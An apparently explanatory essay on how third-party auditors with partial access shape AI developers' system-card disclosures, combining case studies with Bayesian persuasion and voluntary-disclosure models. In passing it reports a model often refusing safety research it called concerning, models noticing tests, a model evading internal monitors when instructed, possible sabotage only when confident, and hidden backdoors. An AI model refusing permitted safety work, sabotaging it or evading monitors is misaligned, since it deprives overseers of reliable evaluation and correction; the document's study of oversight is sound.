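# How partial-access third-party auditors influence developers' safety disclosures

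## What an outside auditor sees and what a developer discloses

Companies that build advanced AI models write much of what the public can read about the dangers of those models. They do this mainly in system cards, which they publish with new models to report their tests, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Many developers also let outside auditors, including government institutes, non-profit research groups and specialist firms, test a model or review their safety claims. These auditors nearly always have partial access, meaning that they get only some of the models, records, staff and time that a full check would need. An auditor with partial access may catch a false claim. It may also change what the developer discloses without catching anything, but the size of that effect is far less clear.

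In November 2025 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI spent eight days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when used as a research assistant inside an AI company. It found no instance of sabotage, though the model often refused safety research that it described as inappropriate or concerning. AISI also found that the model mentioned being tested 12.7% of the time without reasoning, compared with 26.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

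Anthropic published these conclusions in the system card, along with AISI's caveats that it had tested a limited set of scenarios, that the model's tendency to treat scenarios as possible tests complicated the results, and that it had examined only one route to harm, sabotage of safety research. Anthropic added that its internal test results for the early version were consistent with AISI's, but that the released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more often.

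AISI caught no false statement in this case, but about a page of the card would not exist without AISI. Did AISI's presence change anything else in the card?

### Who reads safety disclosures, and why developers hold some back

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), under Anthropic's safety policy as it stood in 2025, test results went to government bodies and to the company's staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body), while the public got summaries.

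Developers hold some things back to protect the public. A full transcript of a test of a model on biological weapons, for example, may name pathogens or describe a way round a safeguard. Developers also hold things back to stop competitors from copying their training methods, or to avoid embarrassment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that developers may worry about auditors uncovering improprieties that create reputational or legal risks. Outsiders find these motives hard to tell apart, because a cut looks the same whatever the reason for it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, describe a resulting standoff in which developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators go without information they need.

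### What partial access means

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: access to the model, information about the model, and time. An auditor can have plenty of one and none of another.

At the lowest level of model access, called black-box, the auditor sends prompts and reads the outputs, usually through an API (a remote interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers). More generous black-box access includes the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and a "helpful-only" variant that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access also shows the auditor the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words and some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt).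 It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further on data the auditor chooses. With white-box access, the auditor can read and alter the activations freely and use gradients, which measure how small changes inside the network would change its output. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Information comes in four kinds: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own tests and their results, and its safeguards. Each can be shared in more or less detail. For internal tests, this ranges from a yes-or-no assurance from the developer to the full reports and transcripts.

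The time auditors are given limits everything else they can do. With three weeks or less, they mostly rely on existing tools and have little chance to build tests for the particular model or rerun failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5.

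The examples below follow from these definitions. Each row takes one kind of access by itself.

| Access | A claim the auditor can check | A claim the auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refuses a given list of dangerous requests | The model has no backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches its behaviour |
| Grey-box | The model still fails a dangerous task after fine-tuning meant to bring the skill out | The model would behave the same if the auditor damped the internal activity linked to suspecting a test |
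| White-box | The model does behave the same under that intervention | The developer has reported every test it ran |
| Full internal test reports | A published score came from a model without safeguards | The developer has handed over all its reports |
| One week of testing | Well-known attacks fail | A patient expert with purpose-built tools would fail too |

Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a gap in another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor is very hard to find by prompting alone, even for an auditor who has the entire training dataset.

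Researchers define the access labels differently. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, along with the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), but Charnock and colleagues would class the documents as information. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, class steering a model through its activations as a grey-box technique, but it would be white-box under the January taxonomy. So a statement that an auditor had "white-box access" doesn't fully specify what the auditor had access to.

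AISI's sabotage test was a black-box test that observed what the model wrote and did in simulated scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. The chain of thought helps an auditor tell a model that cannot do something from one that is holding back, so a clean result for GPT-5 would rest on less evidence.

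Most outside testing still ran through an API in September 2026. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

### Misreporting and withholding

A developer misreports when it states something false about a test or a model, such as by presenting results from an early version as results for the released one. It withholds when it leaves out a true and relevant finding, even if every sentence it publishes is accurate.

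The Opus 4.5 card has two visible gaps of this kind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, spent part of a one-week window testing whether the model could help design biological threats. Anthropic describes the exercise in two sentences and gives no result there. Elsewhere in the card, it says that red-teaming by various third parties showed some increase in risk, though not enough to require additional protections. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration and says it does not publish the results. There may be good security reasons for both gaps, and Anthropic is at least open about the second, but a reader cannot learn from the card how either agency rated the model.

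Unmarked gaps are harder to detect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting of AI tests, includes a prompt about whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it. The proposal calls this a "file-drawer" risk, after the complaint that scientists publish the studies that worked and leave the others in a drawer. Charnock and colleagues mention a related practice, in which some developers report only the scores they got with safeguards switched on. This makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them.

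Partial access limits an auditor's ability to detect withholding more than its ability to detect misreporting. An auditor can expose a false statement by checking that one statement against the model or the records. An omission leaves no statement to check, so the auditor has to reach the same finding independently or see the internal file that contains it. A developer can also avoid having anything to withhold by skipping a test or choosing one that is unlikely to produce unfavorable results. Economists model that choice separately, as a problem of test design.

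### Changing disclosure without catching anything

Fear of being found out is the most familiar mechanism, and a little arithmetic shows why it can work even when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose publishing an unfavourable finding would cost the developer *c*, in lost customers or a delayed launch. If the developer hides the finding and the auditor reveals it, the total cost is *L*, which is larger because the developer now looks dishonest as well. Let *p* be the chance that the auditor finds it, and *q* the chance that the auditor can then make it public. Hiding the finding is the cheaper course only while

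*p* × *q* × *L* < *c*.

If exposure harms the developer ten times as much as disclosure does, any chance of exposure above one in ten makes disclosure the better choice. But the developer influences both *p*, the chance that the auditor finds the problem, and *q*, the chance that the finding is published. Limiting the auditor to eight days of API access keeps *p* low, and a contract that lets the developer block publication can push *q* close to zero. A developer that fears exposure might therefore narrow the auditor's access instead of disclosing more.

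An auditor can also make a developer's silence look worse. Readers draw conclusions from an omission only if they have some reason to expect the missing information. If nobody knows whether a test took place, a card that omits it looks normal. Once readers know that a government institute ran the test, the developer can no longer use the excuse that nobody looked. OpenAI gave AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards their own section in the system card for GPT-5.5, Anthropic included AISI's cyber tests in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and AISI has since run an improved version of its sabotage test on four later Claude models. This custom adds to the pressure to disclose, because readers would probably question a new flagship model's card that left AISI out. In some formal models, this sort of suspicion leads developers to disclose every finding. But the suspicion is much weaker when the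 developer has a respectable reason for silence, and readers have little cause to think the worst of a missing nuclear result.

Until an auditor asks about a finding directly, a developer can withhold it by saying nothing. After a yes-or-no question, the developer must admit the finding, visibly decline to answer, or lie. Charnock and colleagues give the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which obtained an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not verify this, and the attestation did not reveal those results. But OpenAI had put a specific claim on record, which it would have to answer for if contrary results came out.

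All of this pushes towards more disclosure, but an auditor can also reduce it through crowding out. A developer that knows a competent outsider will test for a risk may stop testing for it, or stop writing about it, and leave the work to the auditor. Hurel and colleagues list three functions that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, assigns to outside assessors: confirming that the developer's evaluations are sound, testing its claims by independent methods, and supplementing its own capacity. The forum intends all three to complement internal work, but the third could most easily end up replacing it.

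Nuclear risk in the Opus 4.5 card may be an example of government testing displacing a developer's own. Anthropic runs no internal nuclear evaluations, relies on the government's, and publishes no results from them, so the public sees no scores. I would not put much weight on this one example, because a private company may be unable to run a good nuclear test at all, in which case the government displaced nothing. In the Opus 5 card, by contrast, Anthropic reported five of its own cyber capability evaluations alongside AISI's.

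### The missing comparison

The presence effect is the change in a developer's disclosure that comes from an auditor being there, apart from anything the auditor catches. It equals *D*₁ − *D*₀, where *D*₁ is what the developer disclosed with an auditor present and *D*₀ is what it would have disclosed about the same model without one. Readers can see only *D*₁, because the release without an auditor never happened.

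It is hard to tell whether outside auditors influence a developer's decision to disclose unfavourable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to. Outside testers took part in OpenAI's work on Astra's resistance to misuse, so they may have influenced this disclosure. But OpenAI itself investigated monitorability, and it may have intended to publish the result anyway.

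Comparing releases with and without auditors does not isolate the auditors' effect on disclosure, because developers mostly choose when to invite one. A company that is already open may invite more auditors, and a nervous one may invite them only when it expects good news. Comparing one developer's cards before and after its first audit is also unreliable, because models, laws and public expectations change over the same period. Page counts mislead too, since a card can grow by a page of the auditor's text while the developer's own reporting shrinks. Assigning auditors to releases at random would deal with the problem of developers choosing when to be audited. For AI, the question is still at the proposal stage. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) outlines a simulation in which a developer promises a level of safety work and a regulator later checks and penalises any breach, but it presents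 this as a possible case study and reports no results.

A single case can still help narrow down an auditor's influence on disclosure if we know what the auditor could see and publish, how omitting the audit would have harmed the developer, and which disclosures make no sense without it. For Opus 4.5, AISI had access to an early version and its chain of thought for eight days. AISI also published its own account, *Investigating models for misalignment*, which includes the caveat that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this. The conclusions in the card lack this caveat. Because AISI published separately, leaving it out of the card would not have kept the result private, though how much the omission would have hurt Anthropic is unknown. The best candidate for a presence effect is Anthropic's short comparison of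 the early version with the released model, which addresses a question that arises only because an outsider had tested the early version. The rest of Anthropic's own reporting might have appeared without the audit.

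## A model of a developer that designs its own safety tests

Researchers can use a formal model to calculate what a developer would have disclosed without its auditor, which nobody can observe. In one family of models, the developer reports every result truthfully and influences its readers only through its choice of tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the basic theory. A sender wants a receiver to make a certain decision. The receiver begins with a prior, the probability she gives to each possible state of the world before seeing any evidence, and updates it by Bayes's rule. The sender can influence her only by deciding what evidence will be gathered, because he can't pay her or lie to her.

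### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigations always reveal whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30%.

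The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way, but acquitting all 60 would produce just as many mistakes.

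Bayes's rule limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's possible beliefs after the investigation average to her prior. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A sender can find his best test by plotting his payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot. The curve's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff he can get. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the curve rises in a straight line from the origin to the top of that jump, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

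Two features of the example hold generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. When the evidence leaves her unsure, she is exactly indifferent between two actions. The sender never reveals more than he needs to get the decision he wants. The judge is therefore no better off than with no investigation, because she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

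### When a test protocol works as a commitment

The result depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor chooses the investigation before he knows how it will turn out and must by law report the full outcome. If he could hide an exonerating result, the judge would stop trusting incriminating ones.

An AI developer comes close to this position if, before running a test, it publishes a protocol that fixes everything that could change the result, including the model version, the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the pass mark. The developer would also have to publish the result whatever it was, and outsiders would need some way to check that it had followed the protocol. A developer that promises "biological risk testing" in a policy and leaves the rest for later has committed itself to very little.

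Advance publication matters less if outsiders can check the results. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who chooses a test in secret and whose findings limit what he can claim. Suppose he can prove some good news, meaning that even the most sceptical reading of his claim leaves him better off than silence. Then the receiver learns everything he learned, and he influences her only by choosing what not to find out. If he can also rule out every result worse than the one he got, he does as well as a sender with full commitment.

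An auditor who only confirms that a published score is genuine could therefore help the developer more than its readers. The auditor makes the score believable even if the test was lenient, which puts the developer in the same position as the prosecutor. Escudé finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove only the strongest possible claim, that the state is certainly good, and nobody can check any weaker claim. The sender then has to find out the whole truth to persuade anyone.

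Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender knows no more than the receiver when choosing the test. This assumption fits AI developers poorly, because a developer has watched its model through training and has probably already tried informal versions of the test. It is most reasonable for a protocol written before training starts. A developer that already has a bad result and has made no commitments is instead choosing whether to withhold it.

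### Adding an auditor who raises alarms

The following example, which is the author's own, applies the prosecutor's numbers to AI safety and adds an auditor. A new model is safe with probability 0.3. A regulator approves it if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5, and the developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe. The regulator can stand for any reader whose approval the developer wants, such as a large customer.

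Without an auditor, the developer's best test passes every safe model and 3/7 of unsafe ones. Of 100 models, 60 pass and are approved, including 30 unsafe ones.

Now let an auditor examine each model after the developer has published its test and result. The auditor raises a public alarm on an unsafe model with probability *d*, and never on a safe one. An alarm proves that the model is unsafe, so the regulator rejects it. Silence from the auditor is mild good news. If the regulator's belief before the audit was *m*, its belief after hearing no alarm is

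*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)).

The regulator approves if this is at least 0.5, which means that *m* must be at least (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*). Rearranging gives the belief the developer's own test has to produce before the audit:

*m* ≥ (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

With no auditor, the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.5. If an auditor who catches 40% of unsafe models finds no problem, that probability falls to 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. The developer then needs less evidence of safety from its own test, so it designs a less informative one.

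Let *u* be the share of unsafe models that pass the developer's test. Every safe model passes, so the belief after a pass is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*u*). Setting this equal to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*) and solving gives

*u* = (3/7) / (1 − *d*).

An unsafe model is approved if it passes the developer's test and the auditor then misses it. The share of all models that are unsafe and approved is 0.7 × *u* × (1 − *d*), which equals 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.30 whatever the value of *d*. The share stays constant because the developer responds to a better auditor by letting more unsafe models pass its own test, which exactly offsets the auditor's improvement.

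This continues until *u* reaches 1, at *d* = 4/7 (about 57%), where the belief needed before the audit has fallen to the prior, 0.3. The regulator will then approve any model that doesn't trigger an alarm, and the developer gains nothing by disclosing. The developer can't relax its test any further, so each improvement in the auditor reduces unsafe approvals. At *d* = 0.8, the share of models that are both unsafe and approved is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

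| Share of unsafe models the auditor catches (*d*) | Belief needed before the audit | Unsafe models that pass the developer's test, per 100 models | Unsafe models the auditor stops | Unsafe models approved | All models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 0.30 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 70 | 56 | 14 | 44 |

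The row for *d* = 0.4 shows how misleading an auditor's record can be. The auditor stops 20 dangerous models in every 100, but the public is no safer because crowding out cancels the whole gain. If the developer had kept its original test, the same auditor would have cut unsafe approvals from 30 to 18.

The figure of 4/7 follows from the share of models that are safe. Of every 100 models, 30 are safe, so the regulator will tolerate at most 30 unsafe ones among those it approves. The auditor and the developer must between them screen out the other 40 of the 70 unsafe models, and the developer screens out only as many of those 40 as the auditor does not.

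If the developer can block some alarms, so that each becomes public only with probability *q*, and the regulator can't tell a blocked alarm from a clean audit, then *d* × *q* replaces *d* throughout. An auditor who catches 80% of unsafe models but can publish only half the time is equivalent to one who catches and reports 40%, which is below the threshold and therefore has no effect. The developer has no reason to resist an auditor below the threshold, because it still wins approval for 60 models in 100. An auditor who catches and reports 80% of unsafe models reduces that number to 44.

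The cancellation is exact only because the example is simple. Testing costs the developer nothing, the developer knows *d* in advance, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Most importantly, the regulator takes full account of the auditor's silence as evidence of safety. If the regulator could commit to ignoring that silence and requiring a belief of 0.5 from the developer's test alone, the developer would return to the original test, and unsafe approvals would fall to 18 at *d* = 0.4. The regulator would have to follow this rule even when a clean audit gave it good reason to approve a model that fell short.

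### Readers who can check for themselves

In the alarm example, the audit always takes place. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) study receivers who decide whether to check. Several receivers see the sender's public result, and each can then pay to learn the truth. Their costs of checking differ and are private. The sender wants as many acceptances as possible, but its disclosure cost is proportional to how widely the public result spreads beliefs around the prior. For an AI developer, that cost could represent staff time or secrets revealed to competitors.

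Checking can hurt the sender, because a receiver who was about to accept may discover that the state is bad. It can also help, because a receiver who was about to reject may discover that the state is good, and the sender then gains an acceptance without bearing the cost of the evidence. Which effect is larger depends on the cost of disclosure. Lukyanov and Safaryan first take the case where every receiver accepts at a belief of 0.5, and find that the dividing line is at a cost of 2 on their scale.

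When disclosure costs less than that, cheaper checking either leaves the sender's test unchanged or makes it more informative, and always makes the sender worse off. A bad result from the sender's test is conclusive, so checking can only overturn acceptances. Once checking is cheap enough, the sender makes its good results more convincing so that fewer receivers check. If disclosure is free and checking is as cheap as the model allows, receivers' belief after a good result rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

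Above the dividing line, cheaper checking either reduces disclosure or leaves it unchanged. The sender saves money by making its bad results less conclusive, and relies on some of the receivers who are left in doubt to check and find good news. The sender gains from cheaper checking only if its bad results already leave enough doubt.

In the alarm example, by contrast, disclosure was free and the developer disclosed less. The results differ because the regulator in that example knows that an audit took place, so the absence of an alarm reassures it and lowers the standard for the developer's test. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, a receiver who doesn't check has learned nothing new and still needs a belief of 0.5. A known audit with a known result therefore tends to crowd out more disclosure than an audit that might not happen.

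Lowering the cost of checks can also leave both the sender and receivers worse off. In one example, the prior is 0.3, the disclosure cost is 2.2, and the highest cost of a check falls from two-thirds of the harm of a wrong decision to one-half. Before the fall, the sender uses a test whose bad result is conclusive. Afterwards, it discloses nothing. According to the model's formulas, the share of receivers who check rises from 45% to 60%, but the share who end up knowing the truth falls from 85% to 60% because receivers no longer learn anything from the sender. Receivers' average losses, including what they spend on checks, rise from about 0.19 to 0.21, and the sender's payoff falls from about 0.24 to 0.18.

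These results depend on the receivers' standards for accepting. If those standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, checking creates as many acceptances as it eliminates, and the sender discloses nothing whenever disclosure has a cost. If the standards are bunched around the middle, lowering the cost of checking can increase disclosure when disclosure has a low cost, reduce it when the cost is moderate, and increase it when the cost is high. Readers of a system card have very different standards, so I doubt that the model can predict even the direction of the effect for a real developer.

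The checkers in the model are more like customers than auditors, since each pays for a check to make its own decision. Lukyanov and Safaryan come closer to modeling an auditor who publishes when they add some probability that one receiver's finding reaches all the others. They find conditions under which cheaper checking makes the sender disclose less, slightly wider sharing makes it disclose more, and the sender benefits from both. But if the audience grows very large while the probability of sharing stays fixed, the sender eventually discloses nothing. This does little harm, because receivers learn almost everything from the shared findings.

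Matyskova and Montes (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. Their sender discloses at no cost, and their receiver can acquire any amount of extra information at a cost. The sender does best by telling her enough that she chooses not to investigate, because he can include in his own test anything she would have found out herself. When investigating costs her less, her threat to do it is stronger and his payoff is lower.

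This is the purest presence effect in any of these models, because the receiver never checks anything, yet the possibility that she might still changes what the sender discloses. Matysková and Montes's 2021 working paper shows that, with two states and two possible decisions, such as approving or rejecting a model, the receiver gains when it is easier to investigate.

When the receiver has more than two decisions to choose from, she can end up worse off if investigating becomes easier for her. In one case, she and the sender agree on the direction in which she should act, but she reacts more strongly to news than he would like. He makes his test less informative to keep her from extreme measures. If she can investigate more easily, he makes it even less informative, because a clearer result would tempt her to investigate and then overreact. A developer might behave like this if it thought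 a bad finding called for a patch and expected the regulator to ban the model.

The alarm example lacks this kind of deterrence because nothing the developer publishes can make the auditor stay away. Its auditor also catches the same share of unsafe models whatever the developer has already shown. Matysková and Montes point out that Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) found a similar weakness with only two states and two decisions. A receiver who can buy only one fixed test at a fixed price may be better off with a worse test, because the sender exploits the fact that the test can't be adjusted. A short audit with ready-made tools is closer to the fixed test than to the flexible investigation.

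### When the sender can lean on the institution

So far the receiver has always seen the unaltered test result. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) drop that assumption in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. Their sender commissions a report from an institution and announces how the institution will produce it. With probability *x* the institution is independent and reports as announced. Otherwise the sender learns the truth and chooses the message. The receiver can't tell which has happened.

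For example, suppose a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment, which counts as 2, earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one. A small investment, which counts as 1, earns the firm 3/4 in a good economy and loses it 1/4 in a bad one. The firm makes the large investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and the small one if it thinks the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4.

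If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report. The report gives good news with probability 3/4 in a good economy and 1/4 in a bad one. The firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, so it invests 1.5 on average. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the vague report no longer works, because the firm suspects that the leader dictated any good news. The leader has to order a report that fully reveals the state of the economy. When she can interfere, she sends good news whatever that state is. The firm therefore always sees good news in a good economy and sees it one-third of the time in a bad one. After good news, the probability of a good economy is 3/4, just enough for the firm to make the large investment. After bad news, the firm now invests nothing. Average investment falls to 4/3,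 and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The firm does better with the weaker bank because the leader has to order a more informative report to be believed.

If the bank's independence falls even slightly below two-thirds, no report can persuade the firm to make the large investment, and the leader does best by saying nothing. Investment drops from 4/3 to 1, and the firm's profit returns to 1/4. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the sender would sometimes rather hide the truth, a sudden drop of this kind occurs for some prior and some level of independence. Such a drop rarely occurs right at full independence, so a nearly independent institution is usually almost as persuasive as a fully independent one. In the bank example, the leader loses nothing until independence falls below three-quarters.

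The collapse also occurs in the safety example, but the receiver's gain does not. Suppose the developer's test runs honestly with probability *x*, and otherwise the developer arranges a pass. The regulator will accept passes only if at most 3/7 of unsafe models get one. At *x* = 0.8, interference alone passes 20% of unsafe models, so the official test, when run honestly, can pass at most 2/7 of unsafe models. At *x* = 4/7, it has to catch every unsafe model. Above 4/7, the developer makes up for each loss of independence with a stricter official test, so approvals stay at 60 in 100 and half the approved models are still unsafe. Below 4/7, the regulator believes no pass, and approvals fall from 60 to zero. The regulator makes 30 mistakes per 100 models in both cases.

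The firm gains from being more suspicious only because this forces the leader to reveal some of the useful bad news that her vague report was hiding. When a regulator can only approve or reject a model, a failing result from the developer already shows for certain that the model is unsafe, so more suspicion can't make the developer reveal more bad news. Regulators with intermediate options, such as approving a model for limited release, have more to gain from their own suspicion.

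For AI, the institution could be the developer's safety team or an auditor whose contract lets the developer edit its text. The model fits hidden pressure on staff better than visible redactions, because the receiver in the model never learns that anyone interfered. The developer has a selfish reason to protect its auditor's independence when that independence is near the level where the sharp drop occurs, but it loses nothing by weakening the auditor a little when independence is well above that level.

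### Extra tests in private

A developer can run a safety test it publicly committed to, report the result, and still run other tests that nobody knows about. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) is motivated by drug companies, which have to register some trials in advance but can run more after a drug is approved, and have sometimes concealed or delayed bad results from the later trials. In the paper's model, the sender commits publicly to one test and reports its result. It can then run a limited number of further tests in private and disclose only the results it likes, but it can't fake a result.

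If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests, this freedom makes no difference. If the maximum is five, for example, the sender runs five uninformative tests and publishes all five results, which proves that it is hiding nothing. It then does exactly as well as a sender with full commitment.

The sender may do worse when the receiver doesn't know the maximum. Dai and colleagues show that this depends on whether the sender's best public test ever leaves the receiver with a belief that the sender would want to improve by proving the true state. This never happens in the approve-or-reject example, because the developer already has approval after a pass, and the regulator knows that the model is unsafe after a fail. The developer can therefore still get its 60 approvals in some equilibrium, however uncertain the regulator is about extra tests.

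This changes when the regulator has three options. Suppose it blocks a model if its belief that the model is safe is below 0.5, allows limited release from 0.5, and allows full release from 0.9. These outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 1.5 to the developer. With the prior still at 0.3 and full commitment, the developer would choose a test whose pass raises the belief to exactly 0.5, for an average payoff of 0.60. But if it could run one more private test after a pass, it would run a decisive one and publish the result only if it proved the model safe. The regulator would expect this and treat silence after a pass as a bad sign, so a pass alone would no longer earn limited release. If the regulator thinks the developer is equally likely to be able to run one extra test or none, the developer's best payoff is 0.55 under the formula in Dai and colleagues. Revealing everything would give it 0.45, so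 the regulator's suspicion reduces the developer's gain from designing its own test by a third.

This model is probably the closest of these to what AI developers do. They can rerun an evaluation with different prompts, tools or model versions, and outsiders rarely know how many times they have done so. The file-drawer prompt in *Evaluation Cards* covers part of that number. An auditor with a complete log of test runs could supply the rest, even without seeing any scores. But a reliable count would mainly help the developer, because it would make one well-chosen test persuasive again. Without a reliable count, the regulator's suspicion can lead the developer to reveal more. Dai and colleagues show that if the regulator can't rule out any number of extra tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the developer reveals the truth in its first test and runs no others.

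## A model of a developer that can withhold test results

A developer writes its system card after running its tests, and it can leave out some results unless it promised beforehand to publish them. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s, mostly for companies that know something about their own value that investors don't. They usually assume that a company can stay silent but not lie, because investors could check its figures or a court could punish it for a false one.

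### Why silence can force everything out

Suppose a developer has measured its model's safety on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone else knows that it has a result but not what the result is, and every value is equally likely. The developer wants readers' estimate of the model's safety to be as high as possible.

If readers drew no conclusion from silence, they would estimate a silent developer's result at 0.5, and any developer with a result above 0.5 would publish. Only results below 0.5 would stay hidden, so readers would lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers with results between 0.25 and 0.5 would then publish too, lowering the estimate to 0.125, and so on until readers took silence to mean a result of 0. Economists call this unraveling. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with the argument and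 with starting the research on voluntary disclosure.

Unraveling needs no auditor, because readers' suspicion is enough to cause it, but it does require that publishing not harm the developer. If publishing any result left the developer 0.1 worse off on the same scale, for example by revealing something useful to competitors, developers with results below 0.2 would stay silent. Readers would assume that these developers' results averaged 0.1, and none of the developers would do better by publishing.

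Readers also have to believe that the developer withheld the result because of what it was. Anthropic's card leaves out nuclear results, but readers can infer nothing from that if Anthropic would have kept good results private too.

### When readers cannot tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) changed one assumption by modeling companies that may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. A silent company might be hiding something or might never have looked. Franke and Simons (2023) explain in *Enforcement and disclosure* that unraveling stops because the silent group now includes high-value companies that have no information. Companies with bad news can hide among them.

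The following example is the author's own. Safety *x* is again uniform between 0 and 1, but the developer has evidence of it with probability 0.5. It publishes results above some cut-off *t* and withholds the rest. Readers' estimate for a silent developer, *N*, averages two groups, those with no evidence (whose models average 0.5) and those with results below *t* (whose models average *t*/2):

*N* = (0.5 + *t*²/2) / (1 + *t*).

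A developer with a result exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *N* = *t*. This gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The developer therefore withholds the worst 41% of the results it has and publishes the rest.

A developer can withhold bad results if readers have even a little doubt about whether it has evidence. If readers are 90% sure that it does, it publishes 76% of the time. At 99%, it can still hide the worst 9% of results.

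Unraveling would return if a company could prove that it has no results to hide. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) describes a 2009 result of this kind for clinical trials. A voluntary database of trial results leads to full disclosure if it lets a company with no results prove that it has none. A public register that only records which trials took place is not enough, because a trial can end without a conclusive result.

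An outsider can also remove the doubt by requesting a particular test. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies a decision-maker who relies on a biased agent for updates. When she hasn't requested a test, she can't tell whether evidence is missing or withheld. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find that, where the agent could exploit a neutral schedule of requests, she should be more likely to ask for new evidence after a report that favours the agent. The motivating case is the US waiting list for livers, where sicker patients get priority and hospitals may update a patient's score between compulsory deadlines. Hospitals promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, and hold back changes that lower it until the deadline. For a safety auditor, this would mean pressing hardest for a retest after a clean result, since a developer with a bad result on record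 will volunteer any improvement.

### An auditor who publishes what it finds

We now add an auditor to the example. If the developer has evidence and withholds it, the auditor finds and publishes it with probability *q*. The auditor finds nothing if the developer has no evidence. For now, the developer faces no penalty when the auditor exposes a withheld result. Readers just learn *x*, as they would have if the developer had published it.

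The developer's choice therefore matters only when the auditor comes up empty. In that case silence looks better than before, because the auditor would have exposed some of the developers with bad results. The estimate for silence becomes

*N* = (0.5 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2) / (1 + (1 − *q*)*t*),

and setting *N* = *t* gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0. At *q* = 0.5 the cut-off rises from 0.414 to 0.449, and voluntary disclosure falls from 59% to 55%. The presence effect is negative.

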